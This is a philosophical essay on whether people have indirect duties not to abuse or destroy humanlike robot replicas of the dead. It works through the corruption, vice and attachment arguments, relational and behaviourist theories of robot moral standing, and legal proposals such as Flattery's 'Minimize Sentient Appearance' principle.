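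The condition seems too easy to meet if attachment alone is enough. Someone who passes a neighbour's apple tree every morning may come to love it, but that doesn't give him the right to stop her from cutting it down. The patient's case is more convincing partly because the robot is there to comfort her and the person who wants to hit it has nothing important to gain.

Carruthers is a contractualist, so he thinks moral rules are those that rational people could agree on, or that none of them could reasonably reject. In *Contractualism and Animals* (1992), he argues that someone cannot reasonably reject a rule merely because it conflicts with something he cares about, since almost any rule conflicts with something somebody cares about. Some people care deeply about how others dress, make love or worship. If loving animals were a good enough reason to reject a rule that ignored them, these concerns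 would be a good enough reason to reject rules that leave people free in such matters.

Carruthers nevertheless considers how people's concern for animals could limit what others may do. The owner of a beautiful ancient building may have a duty not to destroy it, because many people care about it. Similarly, needless cruelty to an animal could violate "the right of animal lovers to have their concerns respected and taken seriously." More serious needs override the duty, so the owner may make structural changes if the building is his only home and would otherwise be uninhabitable. By the same reasoning, Ben's attachment would count for little if someone had to break his machine to reach a child trapped behind it, but for a good deal if someone merely wanted to see what was inside.

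This duty mainly covers what people do in public. Carruthers writes that one could tell people who are distressed by private cruelty, "If it upsets you, don't think about it." He regards this as a real weakness of the approach, since most people think it wrong to torture a cat at home, and he ends up relying on the appeal to character instead. It is less clearly a weakness for replicas, because nothing suffers in Carl's basement and so the intuition that privacy makes no difference is weaker.

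In his later essay, Carruthers says that love for one's children and ageing relatives is part of human nature, but that keeping pets may be a local custom. He adds that those who draw up moral rules could therefore prefer a society where people don't form attachments that distort their moral decisions. Attachment to replicas is newer and easier to avoid than attachment to pets, so this could be a reason not to sell them. However, Ben is already attached, and we may discourage people from taking up a dangerous sport and still owe help to a climber stranded on a ledge. Ben's love for his machine also grew out of his love for his sister, which is the kind of attachment that Carruthers thinks any workable morality has to accommodate.

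The philosopher Mary Anne Warren offers another reason to defer to Ben. The last of her seven principles for deciding what has moral status, the Transitivity of Respect, requires moral agents to respect one another's attributions of moral status, as far as this is feasible and morally permissible and within the limits of the other six principles. We should, for example, give a fair hearing to people who regard something as sacred. The principle could explain why destroying an ancient statue can wrong those who revere it, even if its destroyers regard it as an idol.

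As it stands, Warren's principle does not apply to Ben, because he loves his machine but does not attribute moral status to it. A neighbour who wrongly believed that the machine could suffer would have a better claim under the principle than Ben, which seems the wrong way round. Extending the principle to cover attachments as well would require Carruthers's limits, to stop anyone's fondness for anything from binding everyone else. A fair hearing may also end in disagreement. Carl could listen to the neighbour, explain why he thinks the machine feels nothing and remain unconvinced.

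### Bystanders, and humanity in general

Mamak (2022), in *Should violence against robots be banned?*, wants to protect people who may have no attachment to any particular robot. He proposes a law under which "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." His model is Polish law on public decency, which forbids nudity, swearing and drinking in many public places because they make others uncomfortable, but allows them at home. Mamak thinks that violence against robots causes the same discomfort. The penalty would be a reprimand or a fine, with no criminal record.

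Unlike damage to property, the proposed offence covers intentional violence that leaves no serious damage, so someone could break the law by slapping a robot in the street. The law would protect a robot only if it looked like a person or an animal, because a passer-by can see what a robot looks like but often cannot tell what social role it has. A sophisticated robot that looked like a loaf of bread would get no protection. The law would exempt artistic performances and accidents.

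Mamak argues that teaching people robots do not suffer might not remove their discomfort at violence against robots, because people can feel empathy for a robot even when they know it has no inner life. It is harder to explain why the law should forbid causing this discomfort but not others. Mamak admits that people also dislike seeing others spit or scream in public, and that the law does not widely forbid either. He responds mainly that violence against robots is a new problem that will become more common. That is a reason to discuss a law early, but it does not show that people deserve more protection from this discomfort than from the others.

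The proposal also fits poorly with the evidence about attachment. It would not cover Replika, whose users are among the most attached people studied, because a chatbot has no body in a public place, yet it would protect a humanoid robot even if nobody had cared about it. And since Mamak explicitly opposes banning private violence, the proposal gives Carl no reason to stop as long as he stays in his basement.

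The philosopher Sven Nyholm, by contrast, thinks the duty also covers what people cannot see. He holds that we have no duties to robots unless they develop an inner life like that of a human or an animal, but that we should treat humanlike robots with restraint out of respect for human beings. He appeals to Kant's formula of humanity, which forbids treating persons merely as means. On this view, beating a humanlike machine disrespects the humanity in all of us, so the duty would apply to Carl even if he kept his secret for ever and Ben did not exist.

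A reviewer of Nyholm's book *Humans and Robots* points out that Nyholm says only that Kant's formula "could" require some respect for robots, and asks whether it does. There is reason to doubt it, because Kant uses "humanity" chiefly to mean our capacity to set ends and act on reasons, and Carl's machine shares only our appearance. Someone who melts down a wax figure does not insult the human race. Perhaps Carl does insult it, because he enjoys the machine's human face and its pleas, but then the problem is his attitude towards people, which the vice argument already covers. Nyholm's view adds to that argument only if the act is disrespectful regardless of Carl's attitude. But the view would then also seem to condemn an engineer who kicks a humanoid robot to test its balance.

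### The person whose face it is

A person can also have a complaint when a replica copies them, even if they have never encountered it. Sparrow asks each reader to imagine that an ex-partner builds a realistic robot that looks like the reader and sexually assaults it. He finds it hard to avoid the thought that this would be wrong, even if the reader never found out.

In a footnote, Sparrow argues that it is circular to explain why what your ex does is wrong by saying that you would be horrified to learn of it. If there were nothing wrong with it, it is unclear why it should upset you so much, and your being upset is a reason to criticise him only if what he does is wrong anyway. For example, a father may be just as distressed that his daughter is marrying outside their religion, but his distress does not make the marriage wrong, because he has no good grounds for objecting to it.

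This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on offence, including one based on Ben's distress about Carl's basement. If Ben is upset because he thinks Carl is doing something wrong, his distress cannot be what makes it wrong.

But some distress does not depend on a moral judgement. If lightning destroyed Ben's machine, he would grieve without thinking that anyone had wronged him. Such grief can count against destroying the machine, whether or not destroying it is otherwise wrong. The circularity objection therefore does not defeat the attachment argument for Ben's own machine. However, the attachment argument does not give Ben a complaint against Carl, who has taken nothing from him.

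Distress can also be based on fear, which does not presuppose wrongdoing. You might reasonably worry that your ex is rehearsing on the robot what he would like to do to you. That would be a good reason for you to call the police and for him not to frighten you. But if he were dying in a hospice on another continent, with only the robot for company, the fear would disappear, and many people would still think he was wronging you.

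You might instead be upset to learn what he thinks of you. Discovering that a friend mocks you behind your back can hurt even if you don't think his private jokes violate any duty. This also avoids the circle, because you are reacting to his contempt and not to the wrongness of expressing it. But if your hurt at learning of his contempt were the only objection, he could meet it by keeping the robot well hidden, as he has in Sparrow's case.

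A better reply is to accept that there must be an independent wrong and identify it. People plausibly have some claim over how others use their likeness. Someone who secretly films a woman in the shower wrongs her even if nobody else sees the film and she never finds out. If she does find out, her distress is justified because he has violated this claim. Building a double of her in order to assault it may violate a similar claim. The claim cannot cover every use of a person's likeness, since people may caricature or daydream about each other without permission. But a life-size double that its owner can force into any position gives him a kind of access to the appearance of her body that is normally hers to grant or refuse. This explanation gives up the idea that distress makes the act wrong, so Sparrow's objection does not apply to it.

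It also makes Anna's consent important, whether or not Ben minds. If she had sold the firm the right to copy her for any purpose, including Carl's, she could hardly complain that he was using her likeness without permission. If the firm copied her without asking, it wronged her first, and every owner who knows this takes advantage of that wrong.

Anna's claim is harder to defend because she is dead, and Carruthers doubts that the dead have rights at all. But in *Contractualism and Character* he suggests that the way we treat a corpse matters because a corpse is an embodied image of the person who died, and perhaps of persons generally. He thinks people everywhere would therefore understand an attack on a corpse as a symbolic attack on the dead person. A replica of Anna seems to be an even better image of her, since it can talk.

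But what counts as an insult to the dead depends on custom and motive, as Carruthers recognises. Some cultures bury a corpse, some burn it and some eat it. And someone starving on a life raft can use a relative's remains as fishing bait without disrespect. We have no such settled customs for replicas. The two men's motives also differ. The ex-partner in Sparrow's example chooses the robot's face because it is yours, whereas Carl never met Anna and might have bought any model with a woman's face, so it is hard to see his beatings as an attack on her in particular. If he wrongs Anna, it is probably by using her likeness in a way she never agreed to.

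### Secret abuse and replicas that nobody loves

Secrecy removes only some of Ben's possible complaints. If he never learns about something, he cannot grieve over it or take offence at it. But he can still lose an object he values, and people can disrespect him without his knowing, as his lodgers did at their party. They wronged him because the machine was his, he had trusted them with it, and they knew what it meant to him.

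Carl does not know Ben, and Ben has never trusted him. One could say that Carl should guess that the real woman behind the replica has a grieving family. But his case is like that of a man who buys a box of old family photographs at a flea market and uses them as dart targets. The family would be hurt if they walked in, and a considerate person might choose other targets. Still, the man probably does not owe people he has never heard of an apology for what he does alone in his garage. If Carl wrongs Ben in secret, he wrongs him only slightly. The case would be different if Ben had written to ask him to stop. Carl would then know whose feelings he was disregarding, and if he carried on for fun, he would be treating Ben's love as worthless, even if he falsely promised to stop.

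If nobody loves a replica and it is not a copy of anyone, the attachment argument provides no reason to spare it. Coeckelbergh can accept this, because he offers attachment as one sufficient condition among others. The argument might still apply to such a replica if many people cared about replicas in general, as animal lovers care about animals they have never met. Carl's machine would then be like the ancient building that its owner may not knock down because the public values it.

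The comparison with animal lovers is imperfect, however, since they care about unfamiliar animals largely because animals can suffer. If replica lovers objected because they thought Carl's machine was in pain, their distress would depend on a mistake, and the natural response would be to correct it. If they knew that it felt nothing and objected because they found the beatings revolting, Sparrow's circularity objection would apply again. They would do better to say what they value about replicas, such as the skill that goes into making them or their resemblance to the dead. These are reasons to preserve the machines, but Carl could respect the skill by keeping his machine in good repair while continuing to beat it.

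### When relatives disagree

Attachment to a person can also be a reason against keeping a replica of them. Suppose that Ruth, the mother of Ben and Anna, cannot bear to see her dead daughter's face on a machine that pours the tea. Every visit to Ben sets back her grieving, and she wants him to get rid of it. Her pain need not depend on a belief that he is doing wrong, so Sparrow's objection is not a reason to discount it. Coeckelbergh's condition covers only Ben's feelings, because he is attached to the robot. But if the reason for sparing the machine is respect for human feelings, Ruth's feelings must matter as well.

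The attachment argument can therefore support both keeping a replica and removing it. Ownership favours Ben, who bought the machine and keeps it in his own home. Anna's wishes, if she left any, might matter more than either relative's. It also matters that Ruth can partly avoid the machine, while Ben would lose it completely if it were removed. He could switch it off and put it out of sight when she visits, which would spare her most of the pain and leave him without it only for an afternoon. If he refused, he could be criticised on the same grounds as people who hurt him for no good reason.

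Ruth might object to the machine wherever it is because she thinks copying the dead degrades them. Ben could not then satisfy her by hiding it. He would owe her a fair hearing, as Warren's principle suggests, but her distress would not show whether she was right. She would have to persuade him that the copy degrades Anna, perhaps by reminding him that Anna had hated being photographed.

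## What these duties protect and what they leave out

If Carl stops beating his machine because he owes it to his neighbours, himself or Ben, the machine still escapes the blows, so it seems natural to say that the duty protects the machine. That could mean that the duty keeps people from interfering with a thing, that it serves a being's good, or that it gives a being a complaint when someone breaches it. A duty can do one of these without doing all three.

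### Anna's cat and its basket

Suppose that Anna, shortly before she died, made Ben promise to look after her cat. The promise was for the cat's sake, but Ben made it to Anna, and only she could have released him from it, so she held the claim. The cat may have other claims on Ben, but none under the promise. The cat will sleep only in one old basket, so the promise also gives Ben a reason not to throw the basket away. This protects the basket in practice, although nobody made the promise for its sake.

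A replica can at best be in the same position as the basket. Nothing is good or bad for it, so no duty can benefit it. Nobody can wrong it either, so it has no claim to assert or waive. Ben may love his machine for more than its usefulness, but his love doesn't benefit it.

This indirect protection may still be worth having. People who want replicas treated decently might not care why Carl stops, as long as he does. But they should care how easily the protection disappears, which we can test by changing the story one fact at a time.

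### Five tests

In the original story Carl beats one machine and Ben loves another, so it does not suit this purpose. Suppose that Ben goes abroad for a year and leaves his own replica with Carl, who knows how much Ben loves it. Carl beats it every evening because he enjoys what looks like a woman in pain, and his enjoyment expresses contempt for real women. The blows leave no marks, but a neighbour hears the screams and writes to Ben. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that such beatings do make people more dangerous. On all three arguments, Carl should then stop. The table shows what is left of each argument after a single change to the case.

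| Change to the story | Corruption argument | Vice argument | Attachment argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pill blocks all carry-over | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Nobody is attached to the replica | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| The abuse stays secret | Holds | Holds | Holds in part |
| Someone quietly deletes the replica | Fails, and may favour deletion | Fails | Holds |
| The firm never builds the replica | Favours not building it | Gives no objection | Gives no objection |

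Carl takes a pill before each beating that prevents it from affecting how he treats people. The corruption argument requires only that he not become dangerous, and the pill achieves this as well as stopping would. Kant's duty to oneself could still apply if the pill controlled Carl's conduct but let his sympathy grow dull, though a better pill would preserve his sympathy too. The vice argument still holds because Carl feels contempt while he strikes. However, taking the pill to keep other people safe shows some regard for them, which is evidence against the charge of vice.

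If Ben meets someone abroad and loses interest in the machine, and nobody else cares about it, the argument from attachment no longer applies. The arguments from cruelty and character still do, because Carl is as dangerous and as contemptuous as before. If the firm copied Anna without her consent, she may still have had a claim over the use of her likeness, but a replica with an invented face would lack that protection.

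If the neighbour hears nothing and Ben never finds out, Ben is spared the distress, but Carl still treats something Ben loves and entrusted to him as worthless. The corruption and vice arguments do not depend on anyone finding out.

Suppose that instead of beating the machine, Carl switches it off one night and erases its memory because he wants the space. The machine does not plead or show pain, so he has no pity to suppress, and he takes no pleasure in what he does. So neither the corruption argument nor the vice argument counts against deletion, and the only reason against it is Ben's attachment to the machine. The corruption argument may even support deletion. If Carl can't stop beating the machine, getting rid of it will protect people better than promising himself again that he will stop.

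**Never building it.** If the firm cancels the model before making one, Ben may be disappointed, but he can't be attached to a machine that never existed. This test alone doesn't distinguish replicas from people, since most of us think a couple who decide against having a child wrong nobody. But the reasons can differ. A couple might decide against having a child for the child's sake, because a violent relative would hurt it. A firm that decides against building a replica because Carl would beat it can be thinking only of the people around Carl.

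Suppose Carl's victim is instead a woman he has locked in the basement. She has a complaint against him whether or not he takes a pill, even if nobody loves her and nobody ever finds out. She also has a complaint if he kills her painlessly in her sleep, which would be far worse than a beating she recovers from. Two of the three arguments reverse this order for the replica, because they make the beating wrong but not the deletion.

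The first three tests change only facts about human beings. The machine receives the same blows and gives the same screams as in the original story. If all three changes are combined, so that Carl takes the pill, Ben loses interest, and Carl acts from an engineer's curiosity about joints instead of contempt, none of the arguments counts against a hundred blows, though each did before the changes.

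The vice argument holds in three of the five tests, more than either of the other two arguments. But on this argument, Carl's reason for striking the machine is wrong, not the striking itself, so someone with a better reason may do exactly the same thing. The three arguments are more dependable together than separately, because no such pill exists and many people who torment a replica for fun will be expressing some contempt or hurting someone who loves it. As long as people remain roughly as they are, a replica might be fairly safe.

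Indirect duties protect a replica only as long as certain facts about humans hold. This would be a serious fault in the case of animals, but nothing bad happens to a replica that loses that protection. Some philosophers nevertheless think indirect duties leave out something essential.

### The objection that these are not real rights

Flattery defends his argument as a basis for giving robots rights. He uses "rights" broadly, for any protection or assurance a society gives a being through its laws or accepted social norms. His examples include the right to use the parking spaces at one's apartment building and the right to be addressed as "Doctor" at university events. In this sense, robots would have rights as soon as a community enforced a rule against beating them. Flattery calls these rights indirect because the reason for granting them does not lie in the robots. He quotes Michael LaBossiere,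 who calls the corresponding status "ersatz".

Three philosophers have objected that such rights are not moral rights at all, which Flattery calls the "faux rights" objection. Coeckelbergh suggested in 2010 that the reason for giving something moral consideration should lie at least partly in its own well-being or status. John-Stewart Gordon considers it a great weakness that "the object of morality itself is not granted any moral claim". David Gunkel complains that Darling's proposal "remains thoroughly anthropocentric and instrumentalizes others", since it protects robots for our sake.

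Flattery replies that the critics ignore the argument's assumptions, which are that moral standing depends on sentience and that robots are not sentient. If so, robots are not "others" in the morally relevant sense, and using them to protect people is no more objectionable than using a violin to make music. The argument also does not deny the object of morality a claim, because the objects of morality here are human beings. A critic may reject these assumptions, but cannot fairly object that the argument reaches the conclusions that follow from them.

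This is a good answer to Gunkel's charge, and it suggests how to explain Coeckelbergh's intuition. Someone who hears the replica scream feels that he owes something to the machine, so an argument about only his neighbours seems to miss the point. But he is making the mistake Kant called an amphiboly, and people's moral reactions to humanlike machines would lead them to make it whether or not the machines mattered morally.

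Gordon's objection is partly right, because the word "rights" implies more than Flattery shows. The tenant in his example benefits from her parking space, can complain if someone takes it, and can lend it to a friend. A robot can do none of these things. A closer comparison is a historic building that its owner may not demolish. People usually say that the law protects such a building, not that the building has a right. Flattery could speak of rules protecting robots instead of robot rights without giving up anything his argument supports, and Gordon would then have little to object to.

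### Coeckelbergh's four conditions

Coeckelbergh has since developed an indirect account of his own. He proposes that we give a robot "indirect moral standing" if at least one of four conditions holds:

1. Other people would regard someone who did something bad to the robot as a bad person, or as in danger of doing bad things to human beings.
2. A human user has a relationship with the robot, even a one-sided one, and has developed attachment and empathy towards it.
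3. The robot takes part in a joint activity with people, and it is desirable or necessary that the activity continue.
4. Users seriously doubt whether the robot lacks moral standing.

Meeting any one of the conditions is enough to give a robot this kind of standing, and none of them is necessary. The standing is stronger the more fully a robot meets the conditions, but Coeckelbergh expects it to be weaker than the standing a being has in its own right.

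The first condition combines the corruption and vice arguments but makes the result depend on how others see the agent. Coeckelbergh intends this, because he thinks what is virtuous depends on other people's assessment as well as one's own. But this dependence makes the protection less reliable. If everyone Carl knew found his evenings funny, nobody would think him a bad person, and his machine would fail the condition. On the vice argument alone, contempt for women is just as much a vice among men who share it.

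The second condition is the attachment argument. The third adds that people may need the robot, a reason that none of the three arguments includes. Coeckelbergh compares the robot to a guide dog. Harming the dog also harms the blind person who relies on it. If Ben had bad hips and his machine helped him upstairs each night, Carl would have a further reason not to break it. But a stairlift could do the same job, and it seems an exaggeration to say that this reason gives a stairlift "standing". Coeckelbergh can answer that play and teamwork with a social robot involve more than getting upstairs. Even so, the reason to spare the robot is the loss to the people who play or work with it.

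Coeckelbergh's argument for the fourth condition is precautionary. People have made terrible mistakes about the moral standing of animals and of human beings with a different skin colour. An eighteenth-century dog owner who accepted that dogs were mere things might sometimes have doubted it while living with one, and he would have done better to act on that doubt. Coeckelbergh thinks that someone who is unsure whether a robot matters should likewise treat it as having at least some standing, because the moral consequences of being wrong are too serious. One user's doubt is enough to begin with, though others may challenge it, and wide agreement would justify stronger protection.

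Coeckelbergh calls this standing indirect because it rests on a human being's doubt and not on the robot's properties, but that description is hard to accept. A hunter who sees a bush move holds his fire because a person may be behind it. His doubt explains why he hesitates, but he hesitates for the sake of whoever may be there. Likewise, the dog owner risked wronging the dog by ignoring his doubt. On Svoboda's definition, an indirect duty regarding one thing always rests on a direct duty to something else. In the case of doubt, the only candidate seems to be the robot itself.

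The five tests support this conclusion. If Carl's machine might matter for its own sake, he has a reason to stop even if he takes a pill, nobody loves the machine, or nobody finds out. He also has a reason not to delete it, because deleting it might kill someone. A woman's complaint against her captor holds in all four cases, but none of the indirect arguments does.

The fourth condition could be treated as indirect on the grounds that a person who ignores a real chance of torturing someone is reckless, whatever the truth turns out to be. That is plausible, but it makes the doubt relevant through the agent's character, which the first condition already covers. The duty could also be to respect other people's doubts, as Warren's principle about respecting attributions of moral status suggests, but then it is owed to the doubters. Coeckelbergh gives a different reason, the danger of being wrong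 about the robot. The condition also does not protect Carl's machine, because both men know that it feels nothing.

### Theories on which the replica itself matters

Several philosophers would consider the protection that indirect duties provide insufficient. They think we could have duties to a machine like Anna's replica itself, although they disagree about why.

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends what he calls ethical behaviourism, the view that if a robot is "performatively equivalent" to a being that we agree has significant moral standing, we should grant the robot the same standing. A robot is performatively equivalent to such a being if it consistently behaves as that being would in similar circumstances. The match need only be rough, since no two people behave exactly alike.

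Danaher allows that sentience, rather than behaviour, might be what makes a being matter, but points out that nobody can observe another being's sentience directly. We infer that a neighbour is in pain from what she does and says. Even neuroscientists find out which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking the person in the scanner what she feels. Danaher argues that we must either accept such evidence from a robot too or stop relying on it for the neighbour. He imagines someone who learns that their spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology. The spouse is as loving as ever, and it would be remarkably cruel to treat them as a mere thing because of what they are made of.

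On this theory, Carl should treat his machine much as he would treat a woman. Danaher would also object to how the case is set up. In a footnote he considers a "confirmed zombie", a being that we know behaves like a person but has no experiences. He calls it an impossible hypothetical, because no evidence could undermine the evidence of its behaviour. Ethical behaviourism is therefore compatible with the view that a replica without feelings has no standing, but Danaher denies that Ben and Carl could ever know that they own one.

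Outward behaviour probably should not always outweigh other evidence. Danaher counts the workings of a brain as behaviour in a broad sense because others can observe them, but engineers can also observe the workings of a machine. If they found that a pressure switch in the replica's arm simply played a recorded scream, that would surely be relevant, even if the scream sounded perfect. Danaher accepts that further checks can expose a false performance, as when a friend who limps into your office goes running the next day. The disagreement is about whether those checks may include how the machine produces its performance. Wrongly taking a machine for a person can also do harm, since someone might risk his life for it.

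If Danaher is right, robots would get much more protection than the indirect arguments offer. He mentions possible duties not to damage a robot, erase its memories or switch it off without an overriding moral justification, so Carl would have to justify even a quiet deletion. He also suggests that we take seriously a duty of "procreative beneficence" towards robots. The phrase comes from debates about parents, where it means roughly a duty to create the children who can expect the best lives. A manufacturer might then owe its robots some care in designing them, even before they exist.

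Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, argue that moral standing arises from relationships and social practices, including the ways people talk about a being. They reject the usual method of finding out what a thing is before deciding how to treat it. In their view, we first respond to some beings as mattering, then credit them with consciousness or rationality to justify that response. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* discusses this view and Danaher's together as forms of "minimalism" about moral status. On both views, a robot could have moral standing even if no one has settled whether it is conscious.

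Critics such as Henrik Sætra and Sven Nyholm object that how we relate to something depends on its properties, so the relational view still relies on the properties it claims to replace. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without properties. In their view, properties matter as they appear to us within a relationship, and we don't have to establish them beforehand. This answer favours replicas, because a replica of Anna appears to have every property a person has.

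Other critics say the view makes morality relative, since Ben's machine could have standing while Carl's identical one had none, because people relate to them differently. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that communities, not individuals, establish standing. Once established, it is a social fact, so Carl could not cancel it by deciding his machine was worthless.

But whole communities can also be wrong about who has standing. If standing is a social fact, it is hard to explain what mistake a slaveholding society made about the people it enslaved. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think their approach helps us criticise such exclusions by exposing the power behind them. It may, but showing that an exclusion served the powerful does not show that it wronged the excluded. That seems to require a fact about the enslaved people themselves, such as that they suffered and wanted to be free, and no such fact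 is true of the replica.

According to the University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*, Jecker (2021) argues in *Can we wrong a robot?* that we can, because robots have value in their relationships with people. She draws on Eastern philosophy and on deep ecology, which finds value in nature apart from its use to humans, and applies her view to Samantha, a sex robot that someone allegedly raped. A relationship can give a thing value, as a marriage does a ring, but someone who throws the ring into a river wrongs the spouse and not the ring. To conclude that the robot is wronged, one must hold that a being can be wronged even though nothing is good or bad for it. People who think that we can wrong a mountain may well accept this, but DeGrazia and Millum would not, because they base moral standing on interests.

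A more recent proposal shows how easily the two approaches can merge. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, present a framework of graduated moral consideration based on relationships, and say they do not claim that current AI systems are conscious. They want developers to assess the effects of the relationships their products create. But their main cases include the distress of Replika's users and the death of a fourteen-year-old after long conversations with a chatbot. These are harms to human beings, and duties to them are enough to support such assessments without giving the chatbot any moral standing.

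### Protection by law

Legislators can protect a thing without deciding whether it has moral standing. The clearest statement of this kind about robots is in *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a consultation the Université de Montréal launched in 2017. It says that AI development "should not encourage cruel behavior toward robots designed to resemble human beings" or animals. The declaration is a set of principles, not a law, and people and organisations can choose to sign it.

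The clause appears under the principle of solidarity, which concerns the bonds among people and between generations. A separate principle, on well-being, covers all sentient beings, and the drafters could have put the clause there if they had wanted to protect robots for the robots' sake. The clause applies to AI development and not directly to owners, so it gives the firm a reason not to advertise a replica that begs for mercy but does not cover what Carl may do with one he already has.

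Restraining Carl would require a rule that binds owners. Property law doesn't restrict them in this way, which is why Flattery thinks the corruption argument supports a separate law. If Ben owns a replica and lets Carl use it as a punchbag, property law allows it. A law meant to keep Carl from becoming dangerous would still forbid it, because Ben can't consent on behalf of the people Carl might hurt later. But that purpose wouldn't justify stopping an owner from wiping a replica's memory overnight. The law could make slapping the machine a crime and leave erasing its memory legal, which would be absurd if the law existed for the machine's sake.

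Bans on childlike sex dolls show how far a law can restrict owners without benefiting the object. Australia passed such a ban in 2019 and Germany in 2021. Supporters argued mainly that using the dolls could lower a person's inhibitions about abusing real children or make such abuse seem normal. This is the corruption argument. Gordon and Nyholm found that research had not established the predicted effect, but legislators may reasonably act on a suspected danger when the possible victims are children. The bans do not protect the dolls from rough treatment. They apply equally to owners who handle the dolls gently, and authorities enforce them by confiscating the dolls.

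### Building fewer machines that seem to suffer

For humanlike robots in general, the better policy may be not to build them. If we worry that beating lifelike machines will make people crueller, we could instead build them and regulate how owners treat them, but Flattery notices an awkward consequence of his own argument, which is that laws against abusing robots would protect the machines that create the danger to people.

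Flattery thinks that anyone who accepts his argument should prefer not to build robots that appear sentient, unless there are good reasons on the other side. Having fewer of them reduces the risk more effectively than forbidding people to abuse them. Anderson wanted rules wherever there was "any chance" of harm to people, and Flattery replies that such strong caution should apply before the robots become widespread. He adds that giving robots rights would be a new and contentious step, and that social stability is worth preserving when possible. He therefore proposes a principle, "Minimize Sentient Appearance", under which designers should, all else equal, make the robots that people deal with seem as little sentient as possible.

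Flattery's principle goes further than a rule against deception. Margaret Boden and colleagues had proposed that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, so that manufacturers could not exploit vulnerable users. A see-through panel showing the circuits would satisfy them but not Flattery, because he thinks people react to a machine's cries even when they know what is inside it. The Montréal Declaration's clause on imitation is closer to Boden's rule, since it warns against copying human appearance or voice in ways that could cause confusion. Ben and Carl are not confused about their machines, so only Flattery's principle clearly counts against building such machines.

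Flattery is about reactions that people cannot help having when a machine seems to be in pain. It does not mean that designers must avoid anything that people might treat as alive. Some owners treat their robot vacuum cleaners as pets, and many people kept pet rocks in the 1970s, but they chose to do so.

Flattery's principle resembles Bryson's better-known conclusion that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to", but it has a different basis. Bryson wants to prevent a situation in which people own machines they have duties to. Flattery assumes that no such duties could arise, and wants to avoid machines that merely seem to call for them. A replica that feels nothing would satisfy Bryson's rule but still be among the clearest violations of Flattery's.

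The principle is only as strong as the evidence for carry-over, so it is not yet a strong reason against replicas. Kim and McGill's experiments provide some independent support, since people who saw more of a mind in a machine sometimes saw less of one in other people. Flattery also accepts exceptions, such as robots that might improve some people's characters or provide health care that would otherwise not be feasible. Comforting the bereaved might sometimes qualify too, if it really did them good.

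Designers can also apply the principle to one feature at a time. Ben wants a machine with Anna's voice and her way of telling a story, and he has no use for one that screams when someone hits it. A trainee surgeon may need a replica that pleads, but the firm could restrict sales of that model to hospitals. If Carl's machine said pleasantly after every blow that it felt nothing, he would have no cries to get used to and would probably lose interest.

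Flattery observes that animals are not our products, so Kant could only tell people how to live with dogs. A firm can decide not to make another copy of Anna. But once it has sold one to Ben, the best time to apply Flattery's principle has passed, and by the attachment argument the firm has a reason not to take that copy back.
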